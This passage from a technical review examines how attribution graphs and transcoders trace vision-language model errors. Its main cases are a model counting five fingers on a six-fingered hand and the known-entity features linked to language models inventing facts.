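| Hand → five | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| Image embedding → five | 0.6 | 0.21 |
| Error node → five | 0.3 | 0.10 |
| Five → logit for "5" | 5.8 | 0.80 |
| Image embedding → logit for "5" | 1.45 | 0.20 |

A path's strength is the product of the shares on its edges. The path from the image embedding through the hand feature and then the five feature to the logit has a strength of $1.00 \times 0.69 \times 0.80 = 0.55$. The path that skips the hand feature has a strength of $0.21 \times 0.80 = 0.17$, and the direct edge from the image embedding to the logit has 0.20. Together, these three paths account for 0.92 of the influence on the logit, and the error node accounts for the remaining 0.08.

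In this example, the answer depends heavily on the picture but is still wrong for a six-fingered hand. A strong path from the image to the answer shows that the picture influenced the output, but not that the model used the relevant detail.

### Influence and pruning

A real graph has far too many paths to multiply out by hand. Ameisen and colleagues put all the shares into a matrix $A$, with one row per target and one column per source. Each entry of $A$ gives a path of one step. The entries of $A^2$ add up all the two-step paths between each pair of nodes, those of $A^3$ all the three-step paths, and so on. The influence matrix is the total:

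$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. In the invented example, the image embedding's influence on the logit is 0.20 from $A$, 0.17 from $A^2$ and 0.55 from $A^3$. The right-hand side lets the software calculate the total without listing any paths. If the trace covers several possible next tokens, the software averages each node's influence on them, weighted by their probabilities.

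Before calculating the shares, the software takes the absolute value of every edge, so a feature that strongly suppresses an answer counts as much as one that strongly promotes it. This is sensible when deciding what to keep, because suppression can matter a lot. But a feature with a high influence score may have either promoted or suppressed the answer, and the researcher has to check the signed edges to find out which.

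Pruning then removes the less influential nodes. The software ranks nodes by influence score and keeps the smallest set that accounts for a chosen share of the total. In the example, the scores are 0.92 for the image embedding, 0.80 for the five feature, 0.55 for the hand feature and 0.08 for the error node. If the chosen share is 80%, the software keeps the first three and removes the error node. The visible edges into the five feature now add up to 2.6, although its score is still 2.9, so the pruned graph no longer fully accounts for each feature.

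The software prunes edges in a similar way. It scores each edge by multiplying its share of the target's input by the target's influence. Yang and colleagues use thresholds of 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges. Ameisen and colleagues use the same values, which they say they chose by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read.

Yang and colleagues also limit the trace to the 7,500 most influential features. The library applies this limit while it builds the graph, repeatedly estimating which features matter most and tracing back from those. Hanna and Ameisen use the same limit for text, but it is much tighter for pictures. At Yang and colleagues' settings, a ten-token text prompt has at most 16,320 feature activations, so the limit would cover nearly half of them, but it covers less than 2% of the roughly 418,000 possible on the image tokens. Yang and colleagues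 don't report how much influence the limit excludes, though most of the excluded features may hardly affect the answer.

Even after pruning, a graph usually has up to 2,000 features, whereas Ameisen and colleagues' node threshold of 0.8 reduced the graph for a short text prompt about an acronym to 55 nodes. Yang and colleagues need 20 minutes on one H100 GPU to compute a graph for a simple question about a picture. For text, Hanna and Ameisen report times from a few seconds to a minute or two, even for a model with 14 billion parameters. The picture question probably takes longer mainly because its input is longer, although the hardware may also differ.

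### From graph to circuit

The researcher usually starts at the answer and follows the strongest edges backwards, checking what each feature responds to. The researcher then groups similar features to turn the graph into a circuit. Yang and colleagues add up the edges between groups, so ten hand features that each contribute 0.2 to a "five" feature become one arrow of 2.0. The size of an arrow therefore depends partly on how many features the researcher put into each group. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this effect by averaging over the receiving features, giving less weight to those that get most of their input from their own group.

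Grouping matters more with per-layer transcoders because they tend to produce long chains of near-identical features. In one text example from Ameisen and colleagues, an analogy that asks for the country of Copenhagen, the graph contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. A cross-layer transcoder can represent such a chain as one feature that writes to many layers. Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 3.7 with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with cross-layer ones.

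The graphs made by Yang and colleagues contain chains of near-duplicate visual features. One reason may be that the residual stream grows from layer to layer in many models, so a model has to keep amplifying a piece of information to stop later additions from drowning it out. Yang and colleagues suggest cross-layer transcoders as a possible remedy, which could replace a chain with a single feature. That feature is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that it can hide a real sequence of steps in the model.

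The finished circuit shows only selected parts of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately leave out of their simplified diagrams parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features that recognise a prompt as a maths problem. They don't measure how much of the answer the remaining parts explain, and Yang and colleagues don't report such a measurement for their circuits.

### What changes with a picture

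In a text trace, every path begins at a word of the prompt or at an error node. When the prompt includes a picture, the 256 image embeddings are also starting points. Damianos and colleagues match each image token to its pixel coordinates, so they can follow a path from an output word back to a square of the picture. The trace goes back only as far as the output of the vision encoder.

Image tokens attend to one another in both directions, so a feature in the bottom right corner of a picture can contribute to one in the top left. Such an edge runs backwards in position, but every edge still goes from an earlier layer to a later one, so the graph has no loops and the formula for $B$ still works. In a 34-layer decoder, no path can have more than 35 steps.

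Since information can move around the picture in this way, a feature's location doesn't reliably show where the thing it represents is. A hand feature might be active on a square of plain background because attention brought information there from the fingers.

In Yang and colleagues' traces of a sea otter and of Mars, the picture comes before the text, so text tokens can attend to the picture but image tokens can't attend to the text after them. The features on the image tokens would therefore be the same whatever the question was. Anything specific to the question, such as picking out the number of fingers rather than the colour of the skin, has to happen at the text positions. When an image comes first, a researcher looking for a failure to use the right detail should pay particular attention to the edges from image tokens to text tokens.

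Damianos and colleagues traced captions and found that nouns and adjectives depended on a few regions of the picture that matched their meaning. They also paired questions that needed no picture, such as "What is 20 + 30?", with an unrelated photograph, and found that the image tokens had hardly any connection to the answer. This check is useful because a method that always found a path from the picture would be worthless for studying hallucinations. But it is an easy check, and they show example graphs instead of counting connections over the whole set. A harder test would use questions that need the picture, in cases where the model is known to ignore it.

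They also calculate a simpler map of which image tokens mattered. For each feature on an image token, they multiply its activation by the effect that a small change along the feature's direction would have on the answer's logit. They then add up the results over all features and layers to give each part of the picture a single score. A circuit can also show which features link the picture to the answer, for example whether the hand influenced "5" through a feature for counting or one for hands in general.

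### Where vision and language meet

Yang and colleagues used their graphs to study how Gemma 3 4B combines visual and verbal information. In the early layers, they found features for small visual details, such as digits and textures. Deeper layers had features for whole objects. Features that combined how something looks with what its name means appeared only from about layer 20 of 34. They conclude that the model keeps visual and verbal information largely separate until the final layers, where it merges them.

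The Mars trace follows this pattern. An early feature responded to planets in general and fed into more specific ones. These led to a feature that responded to both the word "Mars" and the planet's appearance, and this feature contributed most to the answer. Even in high layers, though, some features grouped things by appearance. The picture of a sea otter activated features that also responded to seals and beavers.

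Yang and colleagues' transcoder training results, however, had led them to place the merging earlier, around layer 15. When they traced a sum shown as a picture, they also found a feature for numbers from 0 to 5 already active in the lower layers, and they accept that the two kinds of information may merge earlier for simple content.

These findings come from people inspecting graphs for a small number of prompts. Yang and colleagues don't define how strongly a feature must respond to both pictures and words to count as joint, and they don't report how many joint features each layer has. Early-layer features are hard to interpret, so the researchers may also have missed joint ones there.

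Evidence from other methods is mixed. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) supports late merging in PaliGemma-3B, another of Google's vision-language models. The model's visual vectors changed little over the first ten layers, while its text vectors kept changing throughout. Copying early visual vectors into late layers left the model's output probabilities close to normal. Attention to the picture increased only in the final layers.

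This doesn't quite match the gradual build-up from textures to objects that Yang and colleagues describe, although both could be true. A vector can stay similar overall while each layer adds something small to it, and transcoders represent what the MLPs add.

Two other papers find that pictures and words connect at much earlier layers. *LatentLens* (2026) compares image tokens with the vectors of words in context, taken after the language model has partly processed them. By this comparison, image tokens have readable meanings at every layer. Even when they first enter the language model, they resemble word vectors from about layers 8 to 16. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) starts with the model's internal vector for a word such as "Jupiter" and generates an image whose vector matches it. For many concepts, the image recognisably showed the right thing, even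 when the researchers matched the vectors at layer 1.

These findings are compatible with late merging, since the model could represent a picture of Jupiter much like the word "Jupiter" from the start but use the picture only late in producing an answer. They are harder to reconcile with the claim that joint features appear only from about layer 20. If the picture and the word have similar vectors at layer 1, we would expect a transcoder there to have at least some features that respond to both. Yang and colleagues have released their transcoders, so other researchers could check this by running matching pictures and words through the model and counting the shared features at each layer.

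The depth at which vision and language merge may also vary between models. *Through the LENS* (2026) compares two models using a method that breaks their internal vectors into local groups. Visual and verbal information merged gradually and late in LLaVA, while in Qwen3-VL they merged early, partly separated again and recombined near the end. Layer 20 is therefore at best a rough guide to where they merge in Gemma 3 4B, and researchers tracing another model would have to find its merging point separately.

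## Why does the model count five fingers on a six-fingered hand?

Yang and colleagues describe only one trace that ends in a wrong answer, the six-finger case, so their argument that circuits can help debug hallucinations depends heavily on it.

### What the trace contains

The prompt, "The number of fingers in the image is", contains no number, so a wrong number in the question can't have caused the model to answer 5. The logit for "6" was no higher than those for unrelated digits such as "7" and "1". If the model had come close to the right answer, we would expect the logit for "6" to be at least slightly higher than those.

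In the graph, Yang and colleagues found a direct path from the image embeddings to features for the number five, and from these to the output "5". The trace suggests that the model took a shorter route than recognising a hand, activating the verbal concept "hand" and recalling that hands have five fingers. The feature that seemed to drive the path represented the look of a hand together with the number five. The researchers found no feature for the number six or for six objects.

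The upper layers also contained features for the number two, which received input from the concept of a hand and from features that make the model say a number. Yang and colleagues suggest that the concept of a hand activates the features for two because animals have hands in pairs. Photographs of people holding up two fingers could explain the link just as well.

The conclusion that the model answered without properly counting depends on whether the hand feature is named correctly. Almost every hand in a photo collection has five fingers, so a feature that detects hands would have much the same top examples as one that detects five fingers. If this feature detects five fingers, the model did something like counting and got the wrong result.

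### Two accounts of the same error

The paper's main text and supplement explain the error differently. In the main text, Yang and colleagues write that the encoder's output heavily emphasises generic "hand" semantics and that the language part amplifies this. Hand features then strongly activate the circuit for five, while visual features for "6" are suppressed to the level of unrelated numbers. In this explanation, the model can count objects in a picture, but stronger signals override the count.

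In the supplement, they stress that the hand feature is visual rather than semantic, and they report no feature for "six" that could have been suppressed. They suggest that the encoder may have represented the sixth finger too weakly or the model may have disregarded it. Later, they lean towards the first explanation.

If hand features suppressed the evidence for six fingers, the graph could show negative edges from those features to a "six" feature or to the logit for "6". Yang and colleagues report neither kind of edge. The low logit doesn't prove suppression, because a model that never represented the sixth finger could produce the same score.

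Yang and colleagues found no feature for six, but that is weak evidence too. The graph contains only active features, so it would omit a "six" feature that the hand features had switched off completely. If "5" had nearly all the probability, "6" may not have been among the output tokens traced, and pruning could have removed a feature whose main effect was to promote "6". Yang and colleagues don't say which tokens this graph covered.

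### The contrast with a sum

Yang and colleagues suspect the encoder mainly because of another trace, in which the picture showed an unfinished sum such as 1 + 2. In that trace, they did find features related to quantity. One was active mainly on charts, with the encoder's attention roughly around the 3 on the axis. Others were active on objects in groups of three. In the middle and upper layers, a group of features responded to mathematical operations, and they think these features carry out the addition. But in their main text they describe the model as computing the sum partly with visual features, so it's unclear where the addition happens.

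The researchers conclude from the group-of-three features that the encoder passes on how many objects a picture shows and that the language part can represent this number. They found no similar features for the six-fingered hand, so they infer that the encoder probably failed to encode the number of fingers.

The two pictures differ in too many ways to support that inference. A sum contains written digits, which the model can read without counting anything. The group-of-three features may have become active because the answer was three, not because the encoder had counted three objects. The features' top examples do suggest that a count of three can reach the language part, but three is much easier to count than six. A picture of six pencils would be a better comparison.

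### Do other models make this mistake?

A single picture can't show that the usual number of fingers caused the error, because many models also miscount things that have no usual number. In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to count black dots and recorded the largest number each could count exactly at least 80% of the time. The limit was 3 dots for Grok 4.20, 7 for GPT-5 mini, 20 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 150 for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Six objects are near or beyond the limit for several fairly recent models. Yang and colleagues don't report whether Gemma 3 4B can count six ordinary objects.

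To isolate the effect of expectation, researchers alter familiar things and compare models' answers with those for the originals. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made changes such as adding a leg to 91 animals, altering logos and flags, and removing pieces from chessboards. They tested five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which all answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly but averaged only 17.05% on the altered ones. One of the seven tasks raises this average because it used optical illusions with yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives about 50%. The average for the other six tasks, which all involve counting, is 11.4%.

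Accuracy was 2.12% for animals with an extra leg. Across all tasks, 75.70% of answers were the ones Vo and colleagues had predicted from the object's usual form or the surrounding pattern. GPT-5 and Grok 4 did similarly badly in another test. Errors this frequent and uniform are hard to explain by poor counting alone.

Removing the background raised average accuracy to 38%, so the surroundings seem to strengthen the expectation, although a plain background may also make the parts easier to count. Writing the subject's name on the picture, such as "Adidas" above an altered logo, lowered accuracy by two to six percentage points. Verbal knowledge therefore seems to add to the error in these models, whereas Yang and colleagues trace Gemma's answer mainly to the look of a hand.

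The strongest models of 2026 do much better, at least when the question names the possible answers. *CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on pairs of generated pictures that differ in one unusual detail. A hundred of the pairs concern counting, and some of these show hands with an extra finger. The table gives the accuracy of four of the models on the counting pairs.

| Model | Altered picture, yes or no | Normal picture, yes or no | Altered picture, four choices | Normal picture, four choices |
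|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 87% | 79% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 78% | 97% | 75% | 96% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76% | 99% | 47% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 97% | 48% | 90% |

On questions with four choices, Gemini 3.1 Pro was about as accurate on altered pictures as on normal ones. Its 96% score on the yes-or-no questions may be partly due to their wording. They take the form "Does the chicken have 2 wings and not 6 wings?", so a model that tends to answer "no" does well on altered pictures and worse on normal ones. GPT-5.4 was much less accurate on altered pictures than on normal ones, and body parts were its weakest category in both formats.

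These scores show that Gemma's mistake is avoidable and not limited to small models. They don't show how much models have improved since Vo and colleagues' test, because the counting questions in that test were not multiple-choice.

Chen and colleagues' error counts suggest a mixture of causes, though they argue that learned expectations best explain why a model succeeds on the normal picture and fails on the altered one. With four choices, a model picking randomly among the three wrong answers would choose the expected number a third of the time. On altered counting pictures, the expected number made up about 63% of the wrong answers averaged over the eight models, and 54% for GPT-5.4. Expectation clearly influences the answers, but many wrong answers were not the expected number, so the models must also have had trouble seeing or counting.

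In one example, the small model Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking wrote out its reasoning about a person with six fingers on one hand. It "counted" by listing thumb, index, middle, ring and pinky, which gives five for any hand. The written reasoning may not match the model's internal computation, but it illustrates how a model can appear to count while reciting what it has learned about hands.

### Where could the sixth finger disappear?

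If the encoder doesn't pass on the sixth finger, the language part has little information to use besides what hands usually look like. The encoder averages neighbouring patches, which might blur a narrow finger into the ones beside it. The low logit for "6" and the missing feature for six both fit this explanation.

Evidence from other models, however, suggests that the error arises after the vision encoder. Vo and colleagues tested vision encoders with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's internal vectors. They report that the probes reached 95.26% accuracy at counting legs, a task that the full models they tested almost always failed. They suspect that the language part interferes with information that the encoder has supplied.

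*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) reports that a model's final answer doesn't always reflect the count information in its intermediate layers. In *RepProbe* (2026), a study of models counting repeated actions in videos, a linear probe could read the count even from the last vector before the output, but the models' answers followed a general preference for certain numbers. The step that turns this vector into logits is also linear, so the count was in a form that this step could have used.

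A probe can read information that the model never uses, so *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds an intervention. The researchers took pictures in which a model counted the black stones perfectly, then replaced the encoder's vectors for three of the stones with background noise. The model's answer fell by exactly three every time. They conclude that when the model fails on larger numbers, the encoder still supplies the count and the error arises later. The intervention covered only numbers the model could already count, so extending the result to its failures is an inference.

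These studies weaken the case for blaming the encoder, though none of them tests Gemma 3 4B on hands. They also show how the main text could be right that the language part receives evidence of a sixth finger but doesn't use it. That explanation has to account for the logit for "6", which we would expect such evidence to raise. Strong features for five could have pushed that logit down, but then a graph that traced "6" would contain negative edges.

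It's also possible that the model represents six but these transcoders have no feature for it. Or Yang and colleagues might have overlooked one, since the top examples of a feature for six things could make it look like a feature for "several things". The missing feature fits both possibilities. But if the transcoders failed to learn it, that would only explain why the cause is missing from the trace, not why the original model answered 5.

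### How models count ordinary objects

In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) used methods other than transcoders to trace how a model counts. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and repeated parts of the study on Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL3.5-8B. Their pictures contained one to ten black dots, coloured polygons or realistic objects such as cats and cars. Qwen2.5-VL-7B counted correctly in 76% of the dot pictures but only 54% of the polygon pictures.

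To find where the model holds the count, researchers made 100 pairs of dot pictures with the same layout but different numbers of dots, such as three and five. They ran the model on the five-dot picture and recorded the model's internal vectors. Then they ran it on the three-dot picture, replacing the vectors of some tokens at one layer with the recorded ones. If the answer changed from three to five, those tokens carried the count at that layer.

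The image tokens carried the count up to about layer 15 of 28. After that, their effect dropped sharply and the last token of the prompt carried the count instead, with the strongest effect at layer 23. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B showed the same shift. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the effect of the image tokens also declined, but the count didn't collect at the last token of the prompt.

Che and colleagues then replaced the output of one attention head at a time and found that only 43 of 784 heads had a clear effect on the answer. Some of these, mostly in layers 18 to 24, attend to the image and turn visual information into information about numbers. Others, in later layers, gather the number information that earlier layers have written. The most influential head, in layer 26, gives only about 3% of its attention to the image. The researchers also translated each head's output into the tokens it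 promotes, and for one head in layer 19 the top token was the Chinese word for three.

Attention therefore plays a large part in moving the count to the answer in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A count that moved from the image to the answer through attention alone wouldn't need a transcoder feature, and would appear in an attribution graph as a direct edge from the image embeddings to the output. If Gemma counts in a similar way, the absence of a feature for six is even weaker evidence that the model failed to register the sixth finger.

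The study offers another possible reason for the contrast with the sum. When Che and colleagues plotted the model's internal vectors for dot pictures, those for one to four dots formed separate clusters, while those for larger numbers increasingly overlapped. A similar pattern in Gemma could produce clear features for groups of three and nothing as clear for six, even if the encoder worked equally well in both cases.

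Dots have no usual number, however, so the study shows how models count when, as Che and colleagues write, they can't rely on memorised facts instead. The tests with extra legs suggest that models often rely on such facts when they recognise the object.

They also used their findings to improve counting. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 8,000 simple pictures of dots and polygons, encouraged selected layers to attend to the objects, and sharpened the attention of the heads they had identified. Accuracy rose from 73.5% to 84.8% on their realistic pictures, and from 58.8% to 64.2% on PixMo-Count, a set of photographs. Ordinary training on the same pictures, without the other two steps, reached 79.8% and 61.7%, which is more than half of each gain. The model had no reason to expect a particular number of dots or polygons, as it does with fingers on a hand, so the improvement may not extend to a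 hand with six fingers.

### A test that could separate the explanations

Matched pictures of four to seven fingers or pencils, like those that would help to name features, could also distinguish between these explanations. Every picture should go through the same editing software, so that a probe can't recognise the unusual hands by traces of editing. The probe should also be tested on hands that it hasn't seen in training. Che and colleagues warn that probes on simple synthetic pictures can exceed 99% accuracy even before the language model has processed anything, and a probe for fingers might likewise learn to measure the area of skin instead of the number of fingers.

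Asking about a normal hand would also show whether the model counts the thumb as a finger. Some people don't, and by their count a hand with six digits has five fingers. A model that counted this way would answer 4 for a normal hand.

The explanations then lead to different predictions, assuming that the model can count six pencils:

| Explanation | Probe on the image tokens | Transcoder features |
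|---|---|---|
| The encoder does not pass on the sixth finger | Cannot tell five fingers from six | A feature for six may be active for pencils, but not for the hand |
| The language part does not use the sixth finger | Can tell them apart | A feature for six is active for pencils, but inactive or outweighed for the hand |
| The transcoders have no feature for six | Can tell them apart, as can probes on later layers | No feature separates five from six, even for pencils |

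The researcher would need to add inactive features to the graph to look for any that the hand may have switched off. These include features whose scores were positive but too low to be among the 48 that the transcoder keeps. Comparing their scores for the five- and six-fingered hands would show whether the extra finger raised any of them.

Copying vectors between the two pictures, as Che and colleagues did, would help locate the layer where the difference disappears. They counted how often the answer switched, but Gemma may answer 5 for both hands, so the researcher could instead measure how much the copied vectors raise the logit for "6" relative to "5".

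The probe on the image tokens is a natural first test because it needs neither transcoders nor a graph. If neither a linear probe nor a more flexible classifier can distinguish five fingers from six, the cause probably lies in the encoder, which the graph doesn't cover.

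## What do traces show about false associations and factual errors?

The six-finger answer doesn't match its picture, but a model can also recognise a picture correctly and then state something false about it. Yang and colleagues' traces of Mars and a sea otter come closest to showing such false knowledge. The model answered correctly in both cases, so the traces show associations that could mislead it but don't link a false statement to a wrong fact it had learned.

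### Mars and the space shuttle

The prompt for the Mars trace was a photograph of the planet followed by the words "This is the planet". In the lower-middle layers, features for planets activated features for rockets and space shuttles. Yang and colleagues argue that this association is purely visual. The input order partly supports them, because the word "planet" comes after the image tokens and can't have activated any features on them.

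The model may still have learned the association through language, because the vision encoder learned by matching pictures with text, and text about Mars often mentions spacecraft. Yang and colleagues write that planet features "reliably" activate the spacecraft features, but they describe this only for the Mars picture. Testing pictures of Saturn or Neptune would show whether the association holds for planets in general.

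It's also unclear whether the association worked against the right answer. The spacecraft features could have helped the model write "Mars", since people send spacecraft there, and Yang and colleagues don't report whether the features' influence was positive or negative. They swapped the Mars features for Earth features, and the output changed to match, but that experiment tested how the model identifies the planet, not what the spacecraft features do.

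The association could count as the cause of an error only if the model wrote something like "a space shuttle approaching Mars" for a picture with no shuttle. A researcher could then trace the word "shuttle" and check whether its support came from the planet features.

### A sea otter that looks like a sea lion

In the first of the two sea otter traces, the model gave "sea" a probability of over 90%. For the second trace, the researchers added "sea" to the prompt and traced "otter".

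A feature for sea lions was present in the first trace and strongly active in the second. The prompt for the first trace did not yet contain the word "sea", so the word can't have activated the feature there. Yang and colleagues attribute the activation to the resemblance between the two animals.

This is the closest either trace comes to an error, because "lion" could also plausibly follow "sea". The 90% probability for "sea" doesn't distinguish the two animals, since both names start with that word. Yang and colleagues give no probability for "otter" or "lion", so we don't know how close the model came to naming the wrong animal. Tracing the difference between those two logits would show how much the sea-lion feature raised "lion" relative to "otter" and which features outweighed it.

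Another feature responded to pictures of sea urchins, sea slugs and sea cucumbers. Yang and colleagues describe it as a feature for animals with "sea" in their names. But all three are also invertebrates that live on the seabed, and a feature for such animals would have much the same top examples. Testing the feature on pictures of crabs and octopuses could help to decide between the two descriptions.

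They also found a feature for the Pacific coast from California to Japan, where sea otters mainly live. The association is accurate, but it could mislead the model if someone asked where a photograph of an otter in a European aquarium was taken. Most such associations are useful, and removing them would probably make the model worse. They cause errors when they outweigh better evidence, and finding out how that happens requires tracing wrong answers.

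### Why a language model invents facts

The most complete trace of a factual error comes from a text-only system. Lindsey and colleagues studied why Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes invents facts and sometimes responds that it doesn't know. They found that features for the Assistant role, which are active whenever the model answers a user, directly activate "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default. When a question mentions a familiar person or thing, "known entity" features suppress the "can't answer" features.

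The researchers compared the basketball player Michael Jordan with "Michael Batkin", a name they made up. Asked which sport Jordan plays, the model answers "basketball". One path to this answer runs through features specific to Jordan, and another starts from the word "sport" and promotes sports in general. Asked about Batkin, the model declines to answer. This is its default response, and Batkin's name activates no known-entity features strong enough to suppress it.

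This arrangement fails when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact it needs. In one case, Haiku recognised a researcher's name and credited that person with a paper they hadn't written. Artificially changing the features made the model answer questions about unknown people or decline questions about famous ones. Lindsey and colleagues are unsure whether the mechanism reflects any deeper awareness of the model's own knowledge or only a guess based on how familiar the name is.

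The circuit explains why the model answered, but not why it chose that paper. Explaining the choice would require a second trace, starting from the words of the title. This error is also different from false knowledge. If Haiku had firmly learned that Jordan played golf, the known-entity features could work correctly and the answer would still be wrong.

### Evidence from open models

Other researchers have found similar features with sparse autoencoders. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They discarded the cases in between.

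For each feature, they measured how often it was active on the last token of a known name ($f_{\text{known}}$) and of an unknown name ($f_{\text{unknown}}$). The score for detecting unknown entities is the difference:

$$s_{\text{unknown}} = f_{\text{unknown}} - f_{\text{known}}$$

For example, a hypothetical feature that is active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones scores 0.85. The researchers scored each feature separately on the four kinds of entity and chose the one with the highest minimum score, so that a feature for obscure films alone would not qualify. They found a feature for known entities in the same way, with the signs reversed. In the 2B model, the scores rose until about layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. The unknown-entity feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and to the film "20 Angry Men", so a small change to a famous name could activate it.

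Ferrando and colleagues then asked the chat version of the 2B model 100 questions about unknown entities of each kind, using random features as a comparison. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model decline to answer almost every time. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it led the model to invent a birth date for a made-up player called Wilson Brown. Removing the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights reduced refusals much more. The effects were weaker in the 9B model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The interventions were also very strong, about twice the length of the residual-stream vector, so they show what the features can do at that strength but not how much they normally contribute.

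The features seem to affect recall as well as refusal. In the 2B model, certain attention heads move facts from the end of a name to the end of the prompt, where the model writes its answer. These heads attended less to unknown names than to known ones. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature on a famous name reduced that attention, which suggests that recognition helps control whether the model retrieves stored facts.

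Ferrando and colleagues also looked for signs that an answer would be wrong when the model did not decline to answer. In an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, a feature associated with words such as "unknown" and "undisclosed" distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 73.2. Given one wrong and one right answer, the feature would rank them correctly about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That could help decide which answers to check, but it is too unreliable to determine whether a particular answer is false.

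### A wrong fact in Arabic

An informal experiment from 2026 used transcoders and the circuit-tracer library to look for the same mechanism in the base version of Gemma 2 2B, in English and Arabic. A base model isn't trained to decline questions, so the experimenter measured the probability of particular answers. The model gave "basketball" a 72.8% probability as the completion of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". For Michael Batkin, the most likely completion was "golf" at 12.1%, and "basketball" had 3.4%.

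The experimenter took the 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin and added them to the Batkin prompt at different strengths. A similar test added the Eiffel Tower's features to a prompt about a made-up tower. The table shows how the probability of the original entity's answer changed.

| Source of the added features | Answer measured | None added | Normal strength | Double strength |
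|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan, English | "basketball" | 3.4% | 8.7% | 12.5% |
| Michael Jordan, Arabic | "ball" | 18.7% | 28.0% | 5.2% |
| Eiffel Tower, Arabic | "Dubai" | 2.8% | 6.8% | 7.5% |

"Dubai" is in the table because it was the model's most likely completion of the Arabic sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is, with a probability of 31.9%. In English, the model's top answer was Paris, at 47.1%. Adding the Eiffel Tower's Arabic features to the prompt about the made-up tower made Dubai more likely there too, although it never became the top answer. The features that carry an answer from one prompt to another can therefore carry a false one, and the method does not distinguish false answers from true ones.

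This is the closest example here of a wrong fact showing up in a model's features, but it doesn't show where the error came from. One possible cause is the Arabic word for tower, "burj", which is also the first word of Burj Khalifa, the skyscraper in Dubai. The word alone can't be enough, because the made-up tower's name also began with it and gave Dubai only 2.8%. "Burj" combined with a famous name might be enough. Tracing the original Arabic sentence could test this by showing whether the features that promoted "Dubai" got their input from "burj", "Eiffel" or both.

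The experiment is weaker evidence for a known-entity circuit. The features taken from the Jordan prompt probably included many for basketball, so adding them may simply have supplied the answer. Removing all 4,697 features from the Jordan prompt lowered the probability of "basketball" to 42.3%, but removing the same number of random features had about the same effect. The experimenter also found 106 features that were active for Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but not for the made-up people. Removing those had less effect than removing 535 random ones. Either recognition is spread over many features in this model, or these transcoders don't separate it out.

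### Could a photograph trigger the same mechanism?

A photograph of a famous building might activate known-entity features just as its name does, and so lead a vision-language model to invent facts about it. The traces of Mars and the sea otter don't show whether this happens, because the model only had to name what it saw. A suitable test would be to ask the model for a fact that isn't visible, such as the year the building opened.

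The mechanism may not carry over unchanged to images. Ferrando and colleagues found their features at the last token of a name, where the model has combined the whole name. A photograph has no such token, so the model has to build up the identity from many image tokens or at a later word. Timing could also matter. In Gemma 2 2B, the recognition features work best from about a third of the way through the network. If a picture's identity becomes available only around layer 20 of 34, where Yang and colleagues first found joint features in Gemma 3 4B, it may arrive after the layers that normally look up facts. However, the evidence that pictures and words align early counts against such a delay, and this comparison of layers is between two different models.

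Models may use separate circuits for pictures and text, which would be another obstacle. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Nikankin and colleagues that visual and textual tasks use largely separate parts of a model. If so, a known-entity circuit found using written names might play little part when the same entity appears in a picture.

Before tracing, a researcher could narrow down the cause of an error by asking the question in different ways. Suppose a model places the Sydney Opera House in Canberra when shown a photograph. If it makes the same mistake when given only the building's name, it has probably learned the wrong fact. If it answers correctly from the name, the researcher can show the photograph again and ask what the building is. A wrong name would point to a failure of recognition, while a correct one would mean that the model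 can recognise the building and has learned its correct location, but doesn't connect the two when it starts from the picture. Tracing would be most useful in this last case, because the researcher could compare the traces for the written and visual prompts and look for the feature where they diverge.

### When the picture contradicts what the model knows

A model can also state a false fact even when it has learned the true one. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, showed five models 469 pictures of everyday things in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. They asked what colour the strawberry in the picture was, and what colour a strawberry usually is. The models were good at the first question, but their accuracy on the second fell to between 17.7% and 55.7%, because they often gave the colour in the picture.

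A model might say "strawberries are usually blue" because it has false knowledge or because the picture shows blue strawberries, and the answer alone doesn't show which. The models got over 90% of these questions right when the picture had its normal colours, but they could have read the answers off the picture. Asking without a picture is a better check, and Ortu and colleagues did this with a dataset that pairs strange scenes with unfinished sentences, such as a wolf howling at the sun with "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, Gemma 3 12B gave "moon" a probability of about 100%. With the picture, "moon" fell to 0.02% and "sun" rose to 44%.

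Across more than 430 such examples per model, LLaVA-NeXT-7B scored the usual word above the pictured one only 27% of the time. For Gemma 3 12B, the paper reports 24% in one place and 18% in another. The cases where the pictured word won are not all errors, since "sun" is the right word for that picture. But they show that a picture can easily displace a fact the model otherwise predicts confidently.

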